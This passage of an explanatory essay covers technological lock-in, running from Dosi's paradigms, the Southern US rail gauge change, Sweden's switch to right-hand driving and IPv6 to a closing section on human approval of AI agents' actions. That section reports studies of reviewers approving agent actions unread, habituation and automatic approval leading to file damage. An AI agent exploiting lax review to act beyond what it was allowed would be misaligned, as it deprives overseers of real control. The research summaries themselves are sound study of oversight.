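Early aerodynamics is a possible example. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, draws on the historian David Bloor's account of a circulation theory of lift that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1894. Mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed it, partly because Lanchester was an outsider and partly because they wanted exact solutions. Engineers at Göttingen, trained to accept workable approximations, developed a similar theory and used it to make useful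 predictions for aircraft. The British eventually adopted the theory. Mabrok presents this as lock-in, but it is better evidence that a second community with different training can correct the first one's mistake.

Nelson and Winter (1977) had described much the same pattern five years before Dosi, in *In search of useful theory of innovation*, and called such directions "natural trajectories". One of their examples was the DC-3, a metal-skinned airliner of the 1930s with low wings and piston engines. For more than two decades afterwards, designers mostly enlarged this kind of aircraft, improved its engines and made it more efficient.

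Another natural trajectory is the mechanisation of work, which has continued in many industries and countries regardless of the relative prices of labour and machines. But Dosi and Nelson concede that nothing about it is strictly natural. In nineteenth-century England, strikes gave employers a reason to look for machines that could replace skilled workers, and Karl Marx attributed the adoption of the self-acting mule to a revolt of spinners. A trajectory that seems to follow from the technology itself may therefore depend partly on who paid for the research.

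### From valves to transistors

Electronic circuits need a component that can switch or amplify a current. Until the 1950s this was usually a valve, a glass tube in which a heated filament releases electrons into a vacuum. Valve engineers worked on heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. An engineer who wanted a smaller circuit would therefore try to make a smaller valve.

Researchers at Bell Laboratories demonstrated the transistor in 1947. It controls the current inside a solid crystal and, unlike the valve, needs neither a vacuum nor a hot filament, so it draws on different science and calls for different skills. Heat loss became less important and miniaturisation much more so. Engineers now worked to improve new trade-offs, chiefly between the density of components on a chip, the speed of computation and the cost per bit. Dosi regards such a change in the knowledge base and the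 aims of research as a change of paradigm, whereas even a much smaller valve would have been normal progress.

Within the new paradigm, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two to three years, a pattern known as Moore's law. That amounts to a roughly tenfold to thirtyfold increase in a decade. The law refers to time, but a related pattern links cost to experience. If X is the total number of units made so far, the cost of a unit often follows

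p = α·X^β,

where α and β are constants for the technology and β is negative. If each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20 percent, β is about -0.32. When total production doubles every year, the cost then falls by 20 percent a year, and after ten years it is 11 percent of what it was. Cost can therefore fall steadily with time even if experience is what reduces it.

Falling costs strengthen the exclusion effect. A rival to the silicon chip that might be ready in ten years has to beat the silicon chips of that time, so few employers will pay engineers to develop such a rival.

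### How a paradigm gets selected

Economists before Dosi mostly explained invention in one of two ways. On the demand-pull view, buyers' wants lead firms to invent what they can sell. Dosi replied that people want countless things, so their wants cannot explain why a particular invention appeared at a particular time. On the technology-push view, science produces inventions and the economy receives them. This view leaves out how money and markets influence what scientists and engineers do.

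In Dosi's account, science determines which directions are possible, and the economic and social environment then affects the outcome at two stages. Before a product exists, firms and governments choose which possibilities to fund according to what looks feasible, useful and profitable. Once several products exist, buyers choose among them. American military and space agencies influenced the early trajectory of semiconductors because they needed small, light and reliable components for missiles and spacecraft, and could pay far more than radio manufacturers.

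Demand seems to steer work within a paradigm better than it starts a new one. The economist Jacob Schmookler found that patents tended to follow sales after a short delay. As cars and tractors replaced horses in the early twentieth century, patents on motor vehicles rose and those on horseshoes fell. However, Christopher Freeman's review of the research, which Dosi and Nelson cite, concluded that most of these demand-led inventions were minor improvements along established trajectories. Early synthetic materials, drugs and dyes did not fit Schmookler's pattern.

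Law also affects which research directions stay open. After the United States changed its intellectual property rules so that researchers could use genetically engineered mice more freely, they used the mice in more varied lines of work. Before the change, researchers may have seen some promising directions but avoided them because of the legal risk, so the exclusion effect does not explain every neglected route.

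### Why the starting point matters

Engineers usually look for improvements close to what they already do. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, call this learning local and cumulative. An invented example with nine possible designs shows how such learning produces path dependence without any influence from other users.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
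|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 10 |

Suppose an engineer tests the designs on either side of the current one and moves to the better of the two if it is an improvement. An engineer who starts with any of designs 1 to 5 ends at design 3, with a performance of 8, while one who starts with any of designs 6 to 9 ends at design 8, with a performance of 12. The nearest design that outperforms design 3 is four steps away, and all the designs in between are worse.

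In Arthur's model the engineer at design 3 could adopt design 8, but in Dosi's theory design 8 may not exist yet. Subsidising its adoption would then achieve nothing, and a government would instead have to pay for research whose results nobody can predict.

Even when a better method exists, a firm may be unable to use it. Cimoli and Dosi argue that much technical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it in practice but cannot fully write it down, so a firm can own the blueprint and still get poor results. Their view differs from standard theories of production, which treat technologies as a set of blueprints from which any firm can choose. Productivity differences between firms support their view. In the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, plants near the top of the range produced over four times as much per worker as plants near the bottom, according to research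 by Chad Syverson that Dosi and Nelson report. Differences in capital per worker do not account for such gaps, although differences in the prices firms can charge may explain some of them.

Prices can also steer invention. In a model from Nelson and Winter's 1982 book, researchers search at random, and prices matter only when the firm compares a new technique with its current one. For example, a firm might use 5 hours of labour and 5 units of energy to make each product, at a price of 1 each. It would reject a technique that needs 4 hours and 6.5 units, because the cost would rise from 10 to 10.5. If the wage were 2, the firm would adopt the technique, because the cost would fall from 15 to 14.5.

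Now suppose the wage does rise to 2, and the firm adopts the new technique and then improves it, cutting both inputs by 10 percent. When the wage falls back to 1, the improved technique costs 9.45, so the firm keeps it rather than return to the old one at 10. The same research on the old technique would have cut its cost to 9. The temporary rise in wages has therefore left the firm with permanently higher costs than it would otherwise have had.

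Cimoli and Dosi expect price changes to have limited effects within a paradigm, because the underlying science limits how far one input can be substituted for another. Dosi and Nelson give the example of very pure silicon, which takes a lot of energy to make whatever the price of energy. Lasting price shocks matter more when engineers are choosing between two paradigms, because the choice may be irreversible.

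### Evidence from patents

Researchers can test these ideas with patents because each one cites earlier patents on which it builds. In a 2007 study of fuel cells, which generate electricity from a chemical reaction, Bart Verspagen treated the patents as a network and looked for its main path. When two later patents cite the same early one, the path goes to whichever has more chains of citations running from it to the newest patents. The analyst repeats this comparison at each fork. Verspagen recalculated the path as later patents joined the network, to see whether the route changed, and concluded that progress had been selective and cumulative, as Dosi's theory predicts.

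In 2009, Roberto Fontana, Alessandro Nuvolari and Verspagen applied the method to Ethernet, the main standard for linking computers in local networks, and found that the path agreed well with the engineering history.

That agreement is useful because main-path analysis proves little by itself. Every citation network has a most-travelled route, so finding one does not show that a paradigm excluded the others. Citations also don't always reflect what an inventor knew. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found in 2006 that patent examiners had added almost two thirds of the citations in the average American patent. Main-path analysis describes a trajectory well, but it cannot show what would have happened on the routes that inventors abandoned.

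Research on the car industry comes closer to testing whether the past steers invention. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents on the internal combustion engine as "dirty" and patents on technologies such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean". Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Firms with a history of clean patents also tended to produce more of them, and the same was true of dirty patents. Patents by other firms had a similar effect.

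Aghion and colleagues used their results to simulate how much carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technologies to overtake dirty ones. A simpler model shows why the size and timing of the tax matter. Suppose a firm has 10 clean and 90 dirty patents, and that without a tax the chance that its next patent is clean equals the clean share so far. The expected share then stays at 10 percent. If a tax doubles the odds that the next patent is clean, the firm will need about 1,520 more patents before its clean ones catch up. If the tax triples the odds, it will need only about 440. If the firm first files another 100 patents without a tax, in the same proportions, both numbers double.

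Firms' past patents may predict their later ones even if earlier inventions don't make later ones easier. A company that has always made batteries, for example, will keep filing clean patents because batteries are its business. Sales records pose the same problem, because lasting appeal and early luck can look alike. Researchers can reduce the problem by following firms over time and comparing each firm with itself as fuel prices change, but this does not remove it entirely. The response to prices is easier to interpret, and it shows that car makers' past did not completely determine what they invented.

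The influence of other firms' patents also points to a possible market failure. A firm choosing between clean and dirty research has little reason to consider the benefit to rivals who will build on its results, just as a network user ignores the benefit to later users. This adds to the market failure that arises when fuel prices leave out the harm from emissions, and to carbon lock-in, the tendency of existing infrastructure and rules to keep fossil fuels in use.

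### Can anyone identify a paradigm in advance?

Critics object that economists identify paradigms only afterwards. If progress continues in one direction, economists can say that a paradigm guided it, and if the direction changes, they can say that a new paradigm arrived. Because the theory fits any outcome, it can't explain why one happened rather than another. The term is also used inconsistently. Dosi applies it to a single technology, while other writers apply it to whole economies in the age of electricity or of information technology.

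Dosi and Nelson's argument is a partial reply. If engineers could combine and adjust technologies freely, products would spread out into every mixture of characteristics that some buyer wanted. Instead, products cluster, and improvements follow a few directions. Cimoli and Dosi add that these directions should hold under different prices and break when the underlying knowledge changes. Both predictions could prove false, so the theory has empirical content.

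Dosi and Nelson also report that analysts have generally found trajectories when they plotted a product's or process's main characteristics over time. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they tend to plot technologies that lasted.

Moore's law is strong evidence that people can sometimes identify a trajectory in advance. In 1965, when the most advanced chips had about 60 components, Gordon Moore predicted that the number would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to it for decades. The prediction may have helped bring this about, since chip makers and their suppliers planned around it.

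But engineers cannot tell from a trajectory when it will end. Dosi and Nelson think a trajectory reduces uncertainty about the future but does not give reliable forecasts of how long it will take to get there, what it will cost or which firms will succeed. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why research clusters in one place than for predicting the next paradigm. Some changes are also hard to date. The transistor was clearly a break from the valve, but it is much less certain whether each later type of transistor was a new paradigm or a step along the old one.

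### The hardware lottery

Unsuitable equipment, rather than a lack of ideas, held back one line of research in artificial intelligence. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples.

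Researchers devised versions of backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, from the 1960s onwards, and it became well known in the 1980s. Training requires enormous numbers of multiplications that can run in parallel, but the processors of the time mostly carried out instructions one after another. Many researchers preferred programs that reasoned with symbols and explicit rules, which ran better on ordinary computers and had their own programming languages, such as LISP and Prolog.

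The chips used to train neural networks came from the video game industry. Graphics processors draw pictures by doing the same simple calculation for many points at once, which turned out to be almost exactly what training requires. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

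Demand for better games helped determine when neural networks succeeded, though that demand had nothing to do with their merits. Networks also needed large collections of examples, which became available only with the growth of the internet. The case supports the claim that existing equipment can hold back a good idea for decades, but it does not show permanent lock-in to a worse one, because neural networks eventually won.

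After neural networks succeeded, manufacturers began to design chips specifically for the calculations in common types of network. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described how a newer type, the capsule network, ran poorly because chips and the software for programming them suited the established operations. A researcher whose idea does not suit existing chips and software gets slower experiments and weaker results, and reviewers cannot easily tell whether the idea or the equipment is the cause.

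### AI tools in software and science

Existing tools may also come to steer how people develop software. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes AI agents that plan, write and test software, then use the results to decide what to do next. Specifications, code, tests and records of past runs used to be mainly products of development, but agents also use them as material for further development. Schieferdecker expects this to create new path dependencies and argues that control over the means of producing software will become more important.

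AI models are trained on far more code in popular programming languages than in obscure ones, so they probably write the popular ones better. Programmers who rely on these models then have a reason to choose popular languages, which adds to the code used to train later models. This could keep a better new language from ever gaining users. But AI agents can also translate old programs into a new language and write the missing tools for it, which makes switching easier. A fair test would compare how quickly new languages spread before and after programmers began to use AI agents, allowing for the quality of the languages.

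Mabrok makes a broader claim about science, which he treats as a search like the one with nine designs. Researchers keep taking the small step that most improves their current framework until no small change helps, although a very different framework might explain more, predict more easily and be clearer. Training, journals and grants favor work within the current framework. Mabrok warns that AI could strengthen this lock-in because it learns from existing science, but he also thinks it could help explore neglected frameworks.

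One of Mabrok's main examples is the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They treat a fluid as continuous, although it consists of molecules, and Mabrok suggests that this approximation may partly explain why turbulence is so hard to analyse. He points to lattice Boltzmann methods, which simulate particles interacting on a grid and often handle complicated flows, such as those through porous materials, more naturally. But researchers have developed these methods and use them, so the example is better evidence that one framework dominates than that it has shut out the others.

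## How locked-in arrangements are replaced

If people abandon a locked-in arrangement only by chance, replacing it can take an extremely long time. In practice, people have escaped lock-in by agreeing to switch together, by using converters, or by waiting until something much better came along.

### When a switch pays

A switch benefits a group of users if

N × g × T > C + K,

where N is the number of users, g is what each gains per year once everybody has switched, and T is the number of years the gain will last. C is the total cost of converting equipment and skills, and K is the cost of coordination, such as negotiating and planning.

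Suppose 1,000 workshops use an old type of pipe fitting. A new type would save each of them 80 a year for ten years, or 800,000 in total. New tools cost 300 per workshop, and getting everyone to agree on a date to switch costs 150,000. The total cost is 450,000, which leaves a surplus of 350,000. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the savings are worth only about 618,000, but that is still more than the switch costs.

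A group of 100 workshops with the same coordination cost would lose money by switching, because it would gain 80,000 and spend 180,000. Switching would not pay for the full 1,000 either if something else were going to replace both fittings within five years.

Meeting the condition does not make a switch happen, because each workshop decides for itself and may not want to go first. A workshop that plans to close next year loses by switching even if all the others switch too. Somebody has to organise the move, and may have to compensate those who lose.

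### Switching on the same day

By the 1880s the South was the only large region of the United States whose railways still used an incompatible gauge of 5 feet. At its borders, steam hoists lifted each car off its wheel trucks and set it down on trucks of the other gauge. This took a few minutes per car, but trains had to queue, and the railways needed yards full of spare trucks. Cars on mismatched trucks also had to run slowly because they could tip over on curves.

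*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross 2019) describes how the Southern railways replaced their 5-foot gauge. Two lines to the Midwest converted on their own in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. In July 1885 the members of the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that fixed freight rates, decided to follow. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both.

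The gauge conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile. One railway spent 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had directly cost it the previous year, so avoiding those costs would alone have repaid its spending in about 19 months.

A railway in the interior of the South would have lost by converting alone, since its neighbours' trains could no longer have used its track. The cartel let the railways agree on a date, and its fixed rates let them recover the cost. Gross found that on shorter routes, the railways' share of the freight carried by rail or steamship rose from 40 to 56 percent after the conversion. Customers got a better service, but freight rates did not fall, so the railways kept the savings, and there was no sign that total shipments grew.

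Gross suggests that without the cartel or mergers, the gauge change might not have happened at that time or on that scale. This is plausible for the interior lines. But the two lines that converted first did not belong to the cartel, and Puffert credits both mergers and cooperation between independent railways with unifying the gauge across the continent.

Sweden needed government action to switch to driving on the right. Its neighbours Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and foreign traffic was growing fast. Parliament received its first bill on the subject about 40 years before the change. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent voted to keep driving on the left, but in 1963 parliament voted almost six to one to switch, and the change took place on 3 September 1967.

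Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, put the cost of the switch at over 600 million kronor, or about $120 million. Earlier estimates were 16 million for a switch in 1943 and 215 million for one in 1959. Most of the rise came from having more buses, signs and junctions to change, and only a small part from general inflation.

The cost of 600 million kronor came to 300 kronor for each of Sweden's 2 million vehicles. To cover it over 20 years, ignoring interest, the benefits had to be worth at least 15 kronor, or $3, per vehicle per year. Officials expected 15 to 20 million vehicles to cross the border in 1970, up from 1.5 million in 1955. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were also rising faster than the number of crossings. Baldwin gives no total for the benefits, but the amount needed was small.

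Several things kept down the cost of Sweden's switch to driving on the right. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so their owners had to pay only for new headlamps. A special vehicle tax covered nearly everything else. Four years' notice let cities postpone road works they would have done anyway, and more than half of the 4,020 new buses replaced vehicles that were due for retirement. Traffic stopped for only five hours in most of the country, though for up to 28 in Stockholm.

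Sweden recorded 1,077 road deaths in 1967, against 1,313 in 1965, according to Popular Science, although many people had feared a wave of accidents. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* reports that insurance claims fell by 40 percent and returned to their old level after two years. The brief improvement probably came from drivers' caution and temporary speed limits rather than the change of side. Two months after the switch, 57 percent of Swedes favoured it and 20 percent opposed it. Some of them may have accepted the inevitable, as Baldwin notes, but a vote taken before the switch was a poor guide to how people would feel afterwards.

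### Gateways

A gateway, or converter between two systems, can make a full switch unnecessary. Suppose each workshop can buy an adapter that provides 60 of the 80 in yearly savings and costs 20 a year to use. Each then gains 40 a year without needing the others to agree, and together they gain 400,000 over ten years. This is more than the 350,000 they would gain by switching, so they keep the old fitting.

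A gateway can also help one system to absorb another. Thomas Edison's first power stations supplied direct current, which they could deliver economically only within about a mile. Alternating current could travel much further because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for use. But city centres were already full of motors and wiring for direct current. The rotary converter, which turns alternating current into direct current, let a company build one large alternating-current plant and still supply those districts. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, examined the converter's part in alternating current's displacement of direct current in the American power industry between 1890 and 1910.

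Direct current took much longer to disappear from buildings. HeraldNet's *New York finally pulls plug on DC electricity* (2007) reports that the utility Consolidated Edison ended direct-current service in November 2007, 125 years after Edison's Pearl Street station opened with 59 customers. The last customers did not have to replace their equipment because, according to a news report quoted by Isegoria, they had converters on their premises. Converters thus helped alternating current take over power generation within about two decades, and also let some customers keep direct current for another century.

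A gateway has delayed the replacement of the internet's older addressing system, IPv4, which has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. In 1994 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, settled on a successor with far more addresses, now called IPv6. A device that uses only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6, so networks have to run both until everyone has the new version.

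Meanwhile, engineers had developed network address translation, which lets many devices, such as the phones and computers in a home, share one public address. *How we measure* (2025), from APNIC, the registry that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, explains that a shortage expected within two years took a decade to arrive because of translation and more careful allocation. About 30 billion devices now share some 3 billion IPv4 addresses, according to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026).

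Address translation eased the shortage of IPv4 addresses, but it makes networks more complicated to run, and services that could not work behind it dropped out of use. Nobody knows how valuable those services would have been, and there is still no general agreement that reliance on IPv4 is failing users, so it is hard to say how much harm this lock-in does.

Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026) reports that 50.1 percent of the traffic reaching Google used IPv6 on 28 March 2026, up from 46.33 percent a year earlier. At that pace, the remaining traffic would take another 13 years to switch. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the share at 42 percent, based on measurements weighted by each economy's number of internet users. Established providers had invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return on that investment. Newer ones, such as the Indian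 mobile network Reliance Jio, had less to abandon and often found IPv6 cheaper.

### Protected niches and subsidies

Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" in 1999 to explain why low-carbon technologies spread slowely even when they seemed to pay for themselves. The existing system can't be replaced all at once, because power stations, pipelines, car factories and filling stations depend on one another, governments have built regulations and agencies around them, and households have chosen where to live assuming they can drive.

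A new technology can instead start in a niche, a market where buyers tolerate its faults or somebody pays them to. Solar cells powered satellites from the late 1950s, when they were far too expensive for ordinary use. Governments later created larger niches. From 2000, German law guaranteed owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. World solar capacity grew from little more than 1 gigawatt in 2000 to more than 2,000 by the end of 2024, or nearly eleven doublings. If each doubling cut costs by 20 percent, a commonly quoted rate, costs would have fallen by about 90 percent.

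Subsidizing solar power was expensive for the countries that started early. By the mid-2010s German electricity users were paying more than €20 billion a year to support renewable power of all kinds, while buyers elsewhere benefited from cheaper solar panels. Hardly any private firm could have recovered such a subsidy, because the benefits were spread so widely.

Solar power also had a gateway, the inverter, which converts the panels' direct current for the existing grid, so each owner could join without waiting for others. In the first half of 2025 solar supplied about 9 percent of the world's electricity. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up about a quarter of new cars sold worldwide in 2025.

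Norway began exempting electric cars from taxes in the 1990s, and by 2025 about 96 percent of its new cars were fully electric. Yet electric cars on its roads did not outnumber petrol cars until September 2024, when diesel cars still outnumbered both. Even after nearly all buyers switch, the old cars take many years to wear out. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so Norway's shift is evidence only that carbon lock-in can loosen in particular markets.

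### Shocks and new generations

Lock-in can also end because of an event that has little to do with the technology, such as the nationalisation that ended the use of Britain's small coal wagons. Such shocks do not reliably end lock-in, though, and farmers sometimes keep spraying even after pests become resistant.

A new generation of products can end a lock-in without any central plan. Films on DVD went on sale in the United States in 1997, and by the middle of 2003 Americans were renting more DVDs than VHS tapes. The discs had a better picture and did not need rewinding. Households could keep a video recorder for their old tapes, so each could switch when it liked, and rental shops could stock both formats. A new generation seldom revives the technology that lost in the previous one, and Betamax, which had lost to VHS, did not return to the market.

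### Practices inside a firm

A single firm's practices are often no easier to change than a railway gauge, even though its managers can order a switch. Jörg Sydow, Georg Schreyögg and Jochen Koch explained why in 2009. In their account, managers at first have a fairly wide choice. An event, perhaps a minor one, then starts a self-reinforcing process that narrows their options. Finally the firm keeps to one pattern of action even when better ones exist. Some variation remains, so Sydow and his colleagues compare the result to a corridor rather than a single track.

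A firm that succeeds early with travelling salespeople might pay them commission, design products that need a demonstration, and promote its best salespeople to management. Each of these choices makes sense given the others. If the firm later opens an online shop, its salespeople lose income, its products are hard to explain on a web page, and few of its managers know how to run the shop.

Sydow and his colleagues argue that breaking such a path requires at least restoring a real choice between alternatives, which means interrupting whatever reinforces the old pattern. In the example, the firm would have to change its commissions and promotions, because an announcement about online sales would not remove the reasons for the old practice.

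Intel moved from memory chips to microprocessors without planning to. It began as a maker of memory chips, and many of its managers still thought of it as one in the early 1980s. But it allocated factory capacity according to how profitably each product used it, which steadily favoured microprocessors. Robert Burgelman, who studied the company from the inside, found that most of the capacity had already moved by the time top managers decided to leave the main memory business in 1985.

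Massimo Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo tested the narrowing stage in an experiment published in 1997. Pairs of people learned a cooperative card game, some practising on hands that suited one method and others on hands that suited another. When all the pairs later played the same hands, they tended to keep the method they had learned first, even where the other was quicker. The experiment is good evidence that shared habits can depend on early experience. It leaves out the pay, careers and equipment that make habits hard to change in a firm, and it does not test how a firm might recover its options.

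### Why some lock-ins last so long

| Arrangement | Time to replace it | Gain from moving early | Who could decide for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern railway gauge | 5 years from the first major conversion | Low or negative for interior lines | A cartel |
| VHS rentals in the United States | 6 years for DVD to overtake | Nearly the full benefit | Nobody |
| Left-hand driving in Sweden | About 40 years from the first bill | None, since it would be dangerous | Parliament |
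| IPv4 | About half replaced after 32 years | Low for established networks | Nobody |

Change was quick where early movers gained even if others did not follow, as with DVDs, or where a small body could commit everyone who had to switch, as with the Southern railways. The replacement of IPv4 has had neither advantage. No authority can set a date for the whole internet to switch, and providers still need IPv4 to reach everyone else, so they get much of the saving from abandoning it only at the end of the transition.

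An authority that can order a switch is not enough to bring it about. Sweden had a parliament all along, but for decades voters saw the cost of switching to driving on the right more clearly than the benefit. Waiting made the switch more expensive, but also more worthwhile, because foreign traffic increased. Delay therefore works against change only when the cost of replacing the installed base grows faster than the gain from switching.

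Spain has introduced the standard railway gauge without converting its whole broad-gauge network. It built its first high-speed line, opened in 1992, to the standard gauge, and the new lines had no installed base to convert. Trains with adjustable wheels, which have run through to France since the late 1960s, reduced the cost of keeping the old lines on the broad gauge.

How long an arrangement lasts is a poor measure of the harm it does. Direct current survived in New York for 125 years partly because converters made it cheap to keep, while the Southern railway gauge disappeared quickly once it became expensive. The most harmful lock-ins may be those in which each user's loss is too small to notice, no converter or other gateway exists, and nobody has the power to set a date for switching.

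## What reinforces human approval and what reinforces autonomous AI

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Its users have to decide which steps need a person's consent. They have faced this choice for only a few years, so researchers can look for self-reinforcing effects as they form.

### Degrees of autonomy

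Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve an AI system's action before it happens, while an autonomous system acts without a person approving each action. Many arrangements lie in between. For example, an agent may work on its own while a person watches and can stop it, or it may ask for approval only when an action looks risky.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. The autonomy they reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Early habits could explain this, but so could differences in temperament or employer.

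An agent that formally needs human approval can also operate almost autonomously in practice if the person approves everything unread. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

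Some feedbacks that favour human approval or autonomous AI only raise the switching costs of one person or firm. They don't draw in other adopters, so they don't bring increasing returns to adoption.

### Data and speed

Usage data is the clearest source of increasing returns for autonomous operation. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) describe an "AI flywheel", in which wider adoption produces data that improve the system. Everyone who uses the same company's system benefits, including people who join later.

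But human approval also produces useful data, which can help developers replace it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an auto mode that replaces the user's approval with an automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that engineers tested this check on risky actions collected from real sessions, including some that employees had refused to approve. If people stop refusing actions, developers will have to find such examples elsewhere.

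Speed also favours autonomy. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who approved every action of a simulated agent spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, 300 approval requests would take up 40 minutes of a person's time. Waiting for a reply can take longer than the approvals themselves, since an agent that requests approval at two in the morning may do nothing until someone wakes up.

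Some firms have arranged their work around agents that act without waiting for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Nuro, a customer, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. This arrangement resembles the interrelated equipment that David described, because going back to approving each action would mean changing the firm's schedules as well as a setting. Anthropic also reports that auto-mode users at its business customers complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), but the teams that chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

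This becomes feedback between firms only if customers or employers start to expect the faster pace. A developer who approves each action would then look slow next to colleagues who don't, and would have a reason to stop doing so.

### Does human skill fade?

Autonomy might also become harder to leave if people lose the skill to work without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after their clinics began using AI routinely. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Budzyń and a co-author said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

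A fall of six percentage points is large, equal to about one examination in 17. But the study only compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and classed the result as a signal from a single study that other research should test.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested it in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

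| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. This weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't rule it out, because the results for the experienced doctors are still statistically compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, and these doctors had used the AI for only a few months. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller retrospective study of six doctors, found that those trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies.

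In all these studies the doctor still did the examination and the AI only pointed things out. People who hand over a whole task get less practice, so they might lose more skill.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models that situation. In the model, a person's skill rises with practice and decays when AI does the work. The person delegates more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse. If the delegated share never changed, skill would settle at a single level. Because the share responds to results, the person can end up with either high skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation.

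With the rate of forgetting that Huang and Vishnoi use in their main example, a person who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI ends up either doing every task alone or in a low-skill state where they delegate everything. The outcome depends on whether the share of tasks they delegate at first is below or above (1 - a)/(1 + a), where a is the AI's skill. This threshold is 33 percent if a is 0.5 and 11 percent if a is 0.8, so better AI makes the low-skill state easier to fall into.

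The conclusion that this state is worse depends on the model's assumption that a person who practises alone eventually reaches perfect skill and the AI never does. Where AI is better than any person could become, full delegation doesn't reduce performance, though it leaves fewer people able to check the AI. The model also describes path dependence only within one person's working life. One doctor's loss of skill doesn't push another towards AI unless the first was supposed to train the second.

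### What approval gains from use

As more firms employ people to review AI systems' actions, courses improve and experienced reviewers become easier to hire. Pedersen and colleagues mention a recent curriculum from Europe's endoscopy society on using AI safely. But Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had taken AI training still followed a model's wrong advice.

Responsibility also favours approval. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less AI autonomy in tasks whose outcome they were answerable for. A liability rule that names a responsible person therefore supports approval at a firm even if no other firm uses it. The rule would create increasing returns if courts, insurers and auditors treated approval as ordinary care, because each firm that adopted approval would make firms without it look more careless. This is plausible, but none of these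 studies measures it.

People also seem to like being asked. In one version of Yan's experiment, participants could set a standing rule to always allow, always ask about or never allow each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

Yet people tend to review less carefully the more they do it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. The study had no measure of code quality, so the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues think habituation is a better explanation, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

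Approval prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Audit routines could counter this decline. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals and showing reviewers how their approval rates change. These routines would probably get cheaper as more firms used them, because firms could share tools and methods. But they also take time, which makes human approval even slower compared with autonomous AI.

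### Better AI makes oversight dearer

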